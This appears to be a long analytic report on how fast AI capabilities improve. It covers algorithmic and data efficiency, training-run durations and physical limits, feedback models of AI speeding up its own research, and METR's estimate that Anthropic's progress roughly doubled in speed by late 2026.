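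A separate problem is that Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the Chinchilla rule with the original 2022 constants. The corrected constants give a gain of about 2.4-fold at the same compute, instead of 3.7-fold. Because they calculate the Transformer's share by taking the Chinchilla gain out of a combined figure, the correction would hardly change their total but would attribute even more of it to the Transformer.

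They may also have understated how much of the gain depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. The estimates differ, but neither is consistent with a constant twofold advantage.

The revised paper still concludes that most gains depend on scale. MIT FutureTech's summary of the first version, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributed 91% of the gain at 2 × 10^23 FLOP to the two innovations. There is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale within the range of the experiments. The size of the gain at frontier scale is much less certain, and a tenfold error in either direction would not be surprising.

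### The case for better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so their experiments couldn't detect gains from better data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whose argument Epoch AI summarises, thinks better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers used to train on largely uncurated web pages. They now filter and rewrite text, generate synthetic examples with other models, and pay experts to write material for the tasks they want a model to learn. Surge AI, a company that supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

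Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, shows how much training compute the right data can save. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with only 3% of its training compute, a gain of about 33-fold. But this figure excludes the compute for the large model, which has to be trained first, so distillation is better suited to reducing the compute needed for an existing capability than to extending the frontier.

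Dwarkesh Patel and Han compared the gains from better model designs and better data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They collected model designs and public text datasets published from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of old and new ones with up to 10^19 FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, while replacing the 2019 design with the 2025 design had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much compute.

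Together, the two changes improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the gains overlap, much as the components did in Gundlach's experiments. The joint rate is about half the usual threefold estimate. Patel and Han suggest several reasons, including that their models were too small to show scale-dependent gains and that the study excluded synthetic data and expert-written material.

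They doubt that data matters as much in frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from training on only the best text, whereas a large one can learn from text of mixed quality. A developer that filters too strictly also runs out of text and has to repeat what is left. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering becomes harmful once training compute is large enough. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, which limits how much further gain better selection can bring.

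Millidge's and Gundlach's explanations are more compatible than they seem, because they can apply to different measures of progress. Steven Byrnes distinguishes these measures in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) and the discussion below it. The threefold estimate of 2024 was based on how well models predict text in a fixed collection. Better training data improves that only slightly, but scale-dependent innovations can explain gains on this measure. On benchmarks, where estimates tend to be higher, data aimed at the right tasks can make a large difference.

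### Byrnes's reassessment

Byrnes concludes that, apart from the Transformer, improvements to the core learning method have probably raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He has separate categories for data, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), new kinds of training such as reinforcement learning, and faster code for particular chips. He considers these important but doesn't think they reflect steady exponential progress in pure algorithmic discovery.

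This led him to question Dario Amodei's guess, from early 2025, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 16,000-fold in seven years. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and the connections between them become a bottleneck, so training falls from 60% of the chips' peak speed to 40%. Engineers then restore the 60%. Amodei might count the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider would see only a larger cluster running at its usual efficiency. Large training runs used 30% of peak speed in 2019 and about 40% in 2024, according to figures a reader collected, which is consistent with this explanation.

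One reader objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, not claiming it had been that high for seven years. Another listed 15 innovations that Gundlach's team had not tested, including Muon, a newer optimiser that may give a twofold gain by itself. A co-author of that paper replied that it covers only the years up to 2023. A third reader noted that a regression can in principle separate the effect of release date from that of compute, because developers also release small models in later years. If those were no better than older models of the same size, the regression would find no progress. In practice, release date and compute rise together so closely in the data that the regression can't separate them precisely.

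Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and his estimate is a judgement based on other people's measurements. The estimate is most useful for checking what the word "algorithm" covers.

### How much of the frontier is scale

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) accounts for differences between companies. It analyzes the scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. It explains the logarithm of each model's odds of a correct answer (the log-odds) in terms of training compute, release period, developer and a remainder specific to the model. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79.

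Shared software progress between the first and last periods was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The periods' midpoints are about 19 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold a year. But small developers needed about 61 times as much compute as the most efficient developer to get the same results. Even within one company, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th to perform equally well. Differences this large strongly support Whitfill's objection, since the usual models assume they don't exist.

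The results are different at the frontier. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues break down the improvement from one to the other as follows.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared software progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
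| Total | +2.5 |

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. Compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement, but GPT-4.5 used compute inefficiently by OpenAI's standards. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to scale. Software mattered much more for models below the frontier. The least compute any major developer used to reach an adjusted score of 15% fell 50-fold.

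The result for the frontier depends on an outside guess that training GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times as much as the largest run Epoch AI has identified. If it took only 5 × 10^26, compute's contribution at the same coefficient would fall from 2.9 to 2.2, which is still most of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from that source, and scale remained the largest factor.

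Another check, limited to the 61 larger models from major developers, weakens the result more. Among these models, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47, while the period effect was 0.80. By the study's formula, shared software progress is then equivalent to multiplying compute by about 51, instead of 7.5. Compute would account for 1.7 of the 2.5-point improvement. The sample is small, but these models are the most relevant to a question about the frontier.

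Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute these models use when answering. When they added ten such models, they found that frontier progress depended less on scale. Their conclusion therefore applies to the years when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pre-training, and fits GPT-4.5 better than GPT-5.

### The same result in less time

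Small public projects give a clearer view of efficiency because anyone can inspect the code. In early 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 168 hours for about $43,000. Nanochat, a project by former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests after three hours of training that cost $73. Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold saving combines 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from optimised code and 8-fold from better data. Excluding hardware, that leaves a 100-fold saving over seven years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

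The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, removes two of these sources. Competitors train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss on the same dataset and hardware, so nobody can set a record with more chips or better text. They have cut the training time by using the Muon optimiser, by computing attention (the step in which a Transformer relates tokens to one another) faster, and by making many smaller changes. One record in 2024 gained 9% just by updating PyTorch, the software library that runs the training.

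The savings have become smaller. A reader of Byrnes's essay posted an analysis, with a summary by Google's Gemini, in which each doubling in the number of records cut training time by about 43% until roughly the twelfth record and by about 31% after that. The records came at very uneven intervals, so these figures don't translate into a yearly rate.

The contest shows that skilled programmers can greatly shorten a training run without more compute, and that the savings on a fixed task get harder to find. It can't measure innovations whose benefits depend on scale, because the model never gets larger. Some of its tricks may fail in a model a thousand times the size, and an idea that helps only at that size would never win a record.

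### What slower compute growth does to software progress

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach's main finding and contrasts two formulas. The usual one multiplies software efficiency S by training compute C to get capability K. The alternative is an extreme case of scale dependence:

K = min(S, C) × C.

Both formulas give the same answer as long as S is smaller than C. Suppose C stops growing at 100 while S starts at 10 and triples each year. Under the usual formula, K also triples each year, from 1,000 to 81,000 after four years. Under the alternative, K also reaches 9,000 after two years but then stops at 10,000, because further improvements don't help with the available compute. We can't tell which formula is right from data from years when compute grew quickly.

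Forethought calculates a less extreme case from the first version of Gundlach's paper. With the actual growth in compute, training efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. For a model always trained with 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Nearly all of this smaller gain comes from the one-time switch to the Transformer, so measurements starting after 2018 would show much slower progress.

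Compute also affects software progress because developers need it to test ideas. Whitfill and colleagues model research as limited only by compute for experiments. In their model, ideas get harder to find, so a steady rate of improvement requires experiments to keep growing. In the long run, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to that of experimental compute, and the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of all research compute. If compute growth halves, growth in time horizons halves too.

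They applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts as reported in 2025, which implied slower compute growth from about 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. They call the scenario mainly illustrative. As a partial test, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use the same algorithms. Time horizons rose roughly as a power of compute, with some levelling off among the largest models. This evidence comes from only two families, and the forecast assumes that neither human nor AI researchers can make up for missing compute.

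A rough calculation shows how much the link could matter. At Genewein's growth rates, compute grows 3.75-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute rises tenfold in 11 months. If spending stops growing, cheaper chips alone increase compute only 1.5-fold a year.

| How software progress responds | Software progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Time for a tenfold rise |
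|---|---|---|---|
| It continues regardless | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 18 months |
| Half of it slows in proportion to compute growth | 2.1-fold | 3.1-fold | 25 months |
| All of it slows in proportion to compute growth | 1.4-fold | 2.1-fold | 37 months |

The evidence supports something between the first row and the last. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data probably explains such recent gains better than scale-dependent algorithms do. Better data and training tasks might keep improving models while compute stays flat. Forethought adds that more compute could make new kinds of innovation possible, so past rates may be a poor guide to what researchers would find at 10^27 FLOP and above, even if compute then stopped growing.

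But a shortage of compute would also make innovations harder to recognise. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas can work only in large models, and a laboratory without the compute for large tests would miss them.

If compute growth slows, AI progress will probably slow only after a delay. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expected compute growth to slow by around 2029 and suggested that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years later. Steady capability gains during that delay would not show that software progress can continue without growing compute.

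## How long a model takes to develop and what can be shortened

Changes in spending take time to affect capability, partly because models take time to develop. During the development cycle, which runs from planning to release, the developer builds or rents a cluster, tries ideas in small experiments, pre-trains and post-trains the model, tests it, and decides when to release it. Developers publish few dates for these steps, and only for a handful of models.

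### The steps and how long they take

A large data centre usually takes about two years to build. xAI reported that it completed its first cluster in Memphis, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days, after others had told it to expect 24 months. It saved time by moving into a disused factory and running gas turbines until the grid could supply more power. The 122 days don't include constructing the building, so the sixfold difference overstates how much faster xAI would be on an empty site. Even so, a company willing to pay for speed can take many months off this step.

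The time saved did not give xAI a lasting lead. xAI trained Grok 4 in Memphis, and OpenAI's GPT-5 matched that model about a month later with far less training compute.

Developers don't publish how long their small experiments take, but a hypothetical example shows what the time depends on. Suppose a cluster could do the final training run in 90 days, and each experiment needs a thousandth of the compute of that run. If the developer splits the cluster into 100 equal parts, each experiment takes nine days. In 90 days the developer can finish 1,000 experiments, but only ten rounds in which the results of one inform the next. More chips would allow more experiments or shorter rounds. Researchers also have to repeat promising experiments at larger scales, which adds rounds.

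Pre-training is better documented. According to Epoch AI figures reprinted by Longterm Wiki, the original Transformer trained for 12 hours on eight chips, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for about two months on around 16,000. Training time rose about 120-fold and the number of chips 2,000-fold, so developers scaled up mainly by adding chips. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* examined 95 runs, the longest of which took six months and dates from 2019. In a comment on that post, a member of Epoch AI says recent large runs take up to 90 days.

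Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* gives the calculation behind the limit of about nine months on worthwhile runs. Suppose a developer has to finish by time T and starts at time S. If the useful work per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, because chips and methods improve, the run yields

F = (T − S) × H₀e^(gS),

where H₀ is the useful work per dollar at the outset. A later start lowers the first factor and raises the second. F is largest when T − S = 1/g. With better chips alone, g was 0.281 a year in an early version of the model, and the best length was more than three and a half years. Software progress shortens it considerably. Later estimates by Epoch AI are 1.35-fold a year for chips and threefold for algorithms, which gives

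12/(ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 8.6 months,

with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. On Ho's best guess of tenfold yearly software progress, the same formula gives 4.6 months. A long run makes less sense when methods improve quickly, so this limit on training time depends on the pace of progress itself.

The best length for a training run also depends on whether the developer can replace chips during the run. The original version of *The Longest Training Run* put the best length at less than three months without replacements and less than 1.2 years with them.

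Developers don't seem to choose run lengths in this way. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* found that the average run used a chip model released about two and a half years earlier, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. Longer runs would have used worse chips if developers were trading length against chip quality, but they didn't. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that hardware improves in jumps too unpredictable to plan around, and that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing chips partway through. The post concludes that the model describes past decisions badly, although most of its upper bounds fit the data. According to a comment from Epoch AI, developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

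Post-training can be quick. The largest run in Khatri and colleagues' study of reinforcement learning used 100,000 GPU-hours, or about four days on 1,000 chips. But a model has to attempt tasks before each reinforcement learning step can update it. If training takes 350 steps, the number in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and each attempt lasts two hours, the attempts alone take 29 days. Developers can shorten this by letting the model start new attempts before the last update is ready. Longer tasks still tend to slow training, and more chips don't help much when the delay comes from waiting for a single attempt to finish.

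Testing a model and deciding to release it can take longer than training it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and said it used the time between to test the model and make it safer. More recent dates come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to confidential information. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one model in July 2026, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. None had been released when METR published its findings on 5 November, at least three months after the first finished training. METR also identified an Anthropic model from 2022 that was never released.

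Thorough outside scrutiny takes a similar amount of time. METR's investigation lasted 11 weeks, about as long as Anthropic took to finish two more models. METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not running a test that a model had to pass before release. But if outside evaluators had to spend 11 weeks on every new model, their work would overlap with the training of the next one or two. A company can also hold back a finished model for safety reasons, or because it would rather use the model itself.

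### More frequent releases

OpenAI took about 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in Epoch AI's September 2026 figures. The rates below are calculated from Epoch AI's scores and these intervals.

| Step | Months between releases | Gain on the ECI | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 24 points | 10 points |
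| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 16 points | 15 points |

The interval shrank by more than half, but capability rose only about 1.5 times as fast because the second gain was smaller. Comparing only these versions also leaves out the models released between them. OpenAI released o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 before GPT-5. It also released GPT-5.6 Sol before GPT-6 Astra, and Sol's score of 162 was four points lower than Astra's.

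Anthropic's releases have come even closer together. It released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Claude Fable 5 in June, and both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the ECI, and Fable 5.1 scored 164 less than three months later. That is a rate of about 6 or 7 points a year, less than half the recent trend. The uncertainty in the scores is larger than the difference between them, so this is not evidence of a slowdown, but it shows how little a single release can add.

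A developer whose models improve by 16 points a year can release that gain all at once or in four steps of four points each. It can also stagger its work, for example by starting a new 12-month development cycle every three months. Once the first model is finished, another comes out every three months, although each still takes a year to develop. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training only a month or two apart, which fits this pattern, but those dates don't show when work on each model began.

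More frequent releases give users a one-time gain, after which progress continues at its old rate. If a developer improves its methods steadily and releases a model every 12 months, its newest public model lags behind its latest methods by an average of six months, plus the time it takes to prepare a release. With a release every three months, that average falls to six weeks. Users then have a model that is about four and a half months more advanced, a gain of 5 or 6 points on the ECI at a rate of 15 points a year.

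Release dates can also make progress look slower than it is, because a company can train better models faster without releasing them any sooner. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a one-time jump and no change in the rate afterwards. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate of the recent rate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

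### Where physics sets a limit

During training, a developer feeds the model a batch of tokens, works out how each parameter should change, and updates them all. The next batch needs the updated parameters, so the updates have to follow one another. Within a batch, thousands of chips can work at the same time. Larger batches therefore mean fewer steps, but with diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use an approximation in which one step lowers the loss by

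ΔL = ΔL_max/(1 + b_noise/b).

Here b is the number of tokens in the batch, ΔL_max is the most a single step could achieve, and b_noise depends on how much the batches differ. When b equals b_noise, a step achieves half of the maximum. A batch ten times as large takes ten times the compute but achieves 91% of the maximum, only 1.8 times as much. The critical batch size is the point at which returns begin to diminish quickly.

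Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data. The size of the model matters much less. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their fitted formula as

B = 22.91 × D^0.47,

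where D is the total number of training tokens. For ten trillion tokens, the critical batch size is about 30 million tokens, and training takes about 340,000 steps. With 100 times as much data, the number of steps rises 11 or 12 times. These figures extend the formula far beyond the models behind it.

Each step also has a minimum duration, because every layer of the network needs the output of the layer before. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify the network to L blocks, each with two matrix multiplications in the forward direction and two in the backward direction. If each of these takes at least a time t_L, however many chips share the work, then the whole run takes at least

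t_min = 4 × L × t_L × D/b.

They estimate t_L at nine microseconds, half for starting a calculation on a chip and half for sending the result between chips. With 100 blocks, one step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. At their assumed batch size of four million tokens, a run on ten trillion tokens needs 2.5 million steps, which take at least two and a half hours. With the larger batch size given by Zhang and colleagues' formula, the minimum is about 20 minutes. Actual runs on this scale take months. To get near the minimum, a developer would need an enormous number of chips, most of which would sit idle much of the time.

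Moving data becomes a problem much sooner. An H100 can do about 300 multiply-adds in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so a square matrix needs roughly 900 rows and columns to keep the chip busy. Spreading a run over more chips cuts the matrices into smaller pieces, and the chips spend more of their time waiting for data. In simulations of three-month runs on H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that chips begin to lose much of their efficiency at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. At about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, the delays between steps make a three-month run impossible.

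Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The first limit is 40 times that, and the second is 40,000 times. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach the limits about 2.3 and 6.6 years after Grok 4, or around the end of 2027 and the beginning of 2032. But if the outside guess of 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is right, developers have already come within a factor of five of the first limit.

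The same analysis gives a rough minimum duration for an efficient run. In its simplified formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the time available, so a run 40 times smaller can be about six times shorter. Grok 4's training could have taken about two weeks instead of months, on roughly 400,000 H100s running close to full speed. Few companies had that many chips in one place, and real clusters don't reach full speed. For runs of this size, the number of chips a company can afford limits how short the run can be, long before data movement does.

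The limits depend on methods that could change. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that their formula could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. They assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it grows with roughly the cube root, which would raise the first limit to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The formula of Zhang and colleagues gives a power between these two, about 0.24, if data grows with the square root of compute. Wider networks with fewer layers would also help, since fewer calculations would have to wait for one another. Better hardware would help less. Present technology may allow at most a tenfold cut in all delays, which would raise the final limit about a hundredfold.

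Money would probably run out first. At September 2024 rental prices of about $3.50 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars.

Every operation also uses energy. Stanford HAI's totals for AI data centres work out at about 1.7 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. At 40% of peak speed, that is about 4 × 10^−12 joules per useful operation. A training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would then need around 11 gigawatts for three months, over a third of the world's AI data-centre capacity. With half the power, it would take six months. The thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. An operation involves many bits, but chips still use several orders of magnitude more energy than the minimum. Energy therefore limits training speed mainly through power supply and the efficiency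 of chip designs.

### Speeding up part of the cycle

If a developer speeds up one step, the others still take as long as before. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the overall effect. If a share f of the total time becomes k times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/k).

Suppose a cycle takes ten months, and a developer makes the steps that fill four of those months ten times as fast. Those steps now take 0.4 months and the others still take six, so the cycle falls to 6.4 months, about 1.6 times as fast as before. Even if the four months disappeared, the cycle would take six months, a gain of less than 1.7-fold. Any large further gain has to come from the other steps. Halving the time they take would bring the cycle down to 3.4 months, almost three times as fast as at the start.

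*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* imagines two futures for AI laboratories and applies the law to the slower one. In that future, AI tools take over tasks with clear right answers but don't produce the new concepts that further progress requires, and researchers work only about twice as fast. In the faster future, the tools design, run and evaluate most experiments, and researchers make discoveries by trying far more ideas. These are scenarios, not measurements, but they show that the two sides disagree about how much of the work AI tools will remain unable to do.

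Amdahl's law assumes that the steps happen one after another. If a company builds a cluster while its researchers run experiments on an older one, finishing the new cluster early doesn't help until the experiments are done too. The law can also underestimate the possible speedup, since a developer may be able to skip a slow step or replace it with a faster one. For example, a developer can reuse an existing pre-trained model and release an improved version after post-training alone.

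METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But METR said that its view had changed several times as it learned more, and that it was not confident in its current assessment. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding also doesn't rule out a bottleneck that slows progress without stopping it.

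### Does the outside world impose a speed limit?

Faster chips don't help when a system has to wait for the events it learns from. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan debated how much this matters. Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton University. Cotra then worked at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy and has since joined METR.

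Narayanan argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Developers have to wait for that experience to build up, and people may not want to be test subjects while a system still makes mistakes. A company can run a thousand trials at once, but if each trial takes a month and every round depends on the last, twelve rounds take a year. Training steps also have to run in sequence, but the shortest step here may last weeks instead of milliseconds.

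Cotra's main objection is that an AI system could learn transferable skills from games, code and simulations, where data is easy to collect, and then need little practice in the real world. She suggests that ten million attempts at video games might reduce the real examples needed to become a lawyer or machine-learning engineer from ten million to 10,000. A developer who could collect 1,000 examples a day would then wait ten days instead of 27 years. Her numbers are illustrative, but the size of the speed limit depends on how well systems generalise.

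Narayanan agreed that strong transfer of this kind would count against his view. He said the most convincing evidence would be a real-world ability developed wholly or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. A reliable shopping agent would also impress him, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall quickly. At the time, he had seen nothing to suggest that more compute alone would make agents reliable.

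They also explained the unreliability of agents differently. Narayanan pointed to the consequences of mistakes. A tool that writes research reports can be useful despite some errors, but an agent that spends a customer's money must make far fewer. Cotra suspected that AI systems lacked one or two general abilities, such as noticing their own errors and learning from few examples. If developers added these, reliability might improve in many fields at once, without a long period of practice in each. Narayanan thought a long period was more likely but said it was "not logically required."

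The disagreement matters most for AI research. Cotra worries that companies will use their systems mainly to develop better AI, and turn to other uses only when the systems are much more capable. Narayanan considers this unlikely, because he thinks much of the learning has to happen through deployment. He said he would substantially change his views if he saw companies defer to AI systems across broad areas, including team leadership and purchasing.

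METR's investigation at Anthropic provided some of the inside information Cotra and Narayanan had both wanted. According to The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models to speed up their work, while human researchers remained in control. This supports Cotra's claim that a company can make progress internally before it releases the results. But staff relying on models in this way is less than the broad deference Narayanan described, and the finding doesn't show whether those models could handle unfamiliar work outside the company. AI research is also an easy case for Cotra's side, because researchers can often test an idea on a computer within days, whereas a new medicine or business plan may take years to test.

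## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI researchers do most of their work on computers, so AI systems can help with more of it than they can in medicine or manufacturing. If better systems help researchers build the next ones faster, progress could speed up even if nobody spent more.

AI research uplift is the factor by which AI tools speed up either the work of AI researchers or the progress of a laboratory. The two speedups can differ widely, because a researcher who writes code ten times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

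### The feedback model

Research effort raises software efficiency, S, which is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Better software gives the developer AI systems that are more capable or cheaper to run, and these systems add to the research effort. The opposing force is that researchers find the easier ideas first, so each improvement takes more effort than the last. In its simplest form, the model is

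S = E^r.

E is all the research effort so far, and both E and S start at 1. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times S doubles when E doubles once.

A high r leads to acceleration only if the technology contributes to its own research. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, the chip industry doubled its research effort every ten years while chip density doubled every two. When effort grows at a steady rate, the cumulative total grows at the same rate, so each doubling of the total brought five doublings of density, and r was about 5. Even so, progress in chips didn't accelerate, because people did the research and denser chips added little to their effort.

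Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling S doubles the rate at which they supply effort on the same chips. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the systems now supply effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table below, the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
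|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6, 4.8 | 40 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 0.75 | 12, 15.1, 19, 24, 30.2 | 100 months |

If r is above 1, better systems add effort faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress accelerates. If r stayed at 1.5, the formula would produce infinitely many doublings in under five years, so at some point r would have to fall or another limit would have to slow progress. If r is below 1, AI systems still help, but each improvement takes longer than the last.

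People still direct the research today, so it is more realistic to assume that AI tools only assist them. Suppose research effort has doubled every year for a long time, and a new tool then makes all of it twice as productive. Software progress immediately doubles in speed. But the extra effort uses up ideas sooner, so progress is only 1.33 times as fast as before the tool arrived after one year, and 1.14 times as fast after two. The boost fades whatever the value of r. To keep progress at twice its old pace, total effort would have to quadruple every year instead of doubling, so the tools' contribution would have to double every year.

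### When research also needs compute

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better AI systems don't supply more chips. A common way to represent this is

R = L^a × K^(1−a).

R is research effort per year, L is the labour of people and AI systems, K is the compute available for experiments, and a is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. If K stays fixed, doubling the labour multiplies effort by only 2^a. The feedback then accelerates progress only if a × r is above 1. If labour and compute have equal weights, r has to exceed 2. The systems in the first row of the table, with r at 1.5, would then take 12, 13.5, 15.1, 17 and 19 months for their first five doublings, so progress would slow modestly instead of accelerating.

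This formula assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute, though less and less effectively. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, where compute for experiments is the only limit, additional AI researchers make no difference. However, better algorithms reduce the compute a given experiment needs, which weakens the bottleneck for ideas that researchers can test at small scale.

Training compute also limits the loop. A new method can't add to research effort until a developer has trained a system with it, which takes months. If the method's gains depend on scale, they stop growing when training compute stops growing. A developer can ease both limits by buying more chips, but the pace then depends on spending again.

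It is hard to tell whether r is above 1 for AI software. If software efficiency triples each year, it doubles about 1.6 times a year. r is then 1.6 if cumulative research effort doubles once a year, but 0.8 if effort doubles twice a year. An outsider would need a laboratory's records of both efficiency and effort to tell which figure is right, and METR recently saw such records at Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

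METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. According to the METR text that Zvi quotes, Anthropic shared material including benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, counts of code and spending on AI agents. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR didn't try the unreleased models itself.

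The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also describes the same speedup by saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it, a comparison Chan and Huamani quote in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

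METR also made an overall judgement using evidence beyond the index. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the truth were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Some members disagreed.

METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

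According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a passage that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR explained that a marked acceleration had seemed unlikely because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. Other inputs would probably have to grow a great deal to make up for both.

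### How firm the estimate is

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies. Under other assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

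When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look larger than they were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The record on Epoch AI's public index, which covers every developer, has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, and that rate has not doubled. But the record excludes Anthropic's unreleased models, which most strengthened the case for acceleration.

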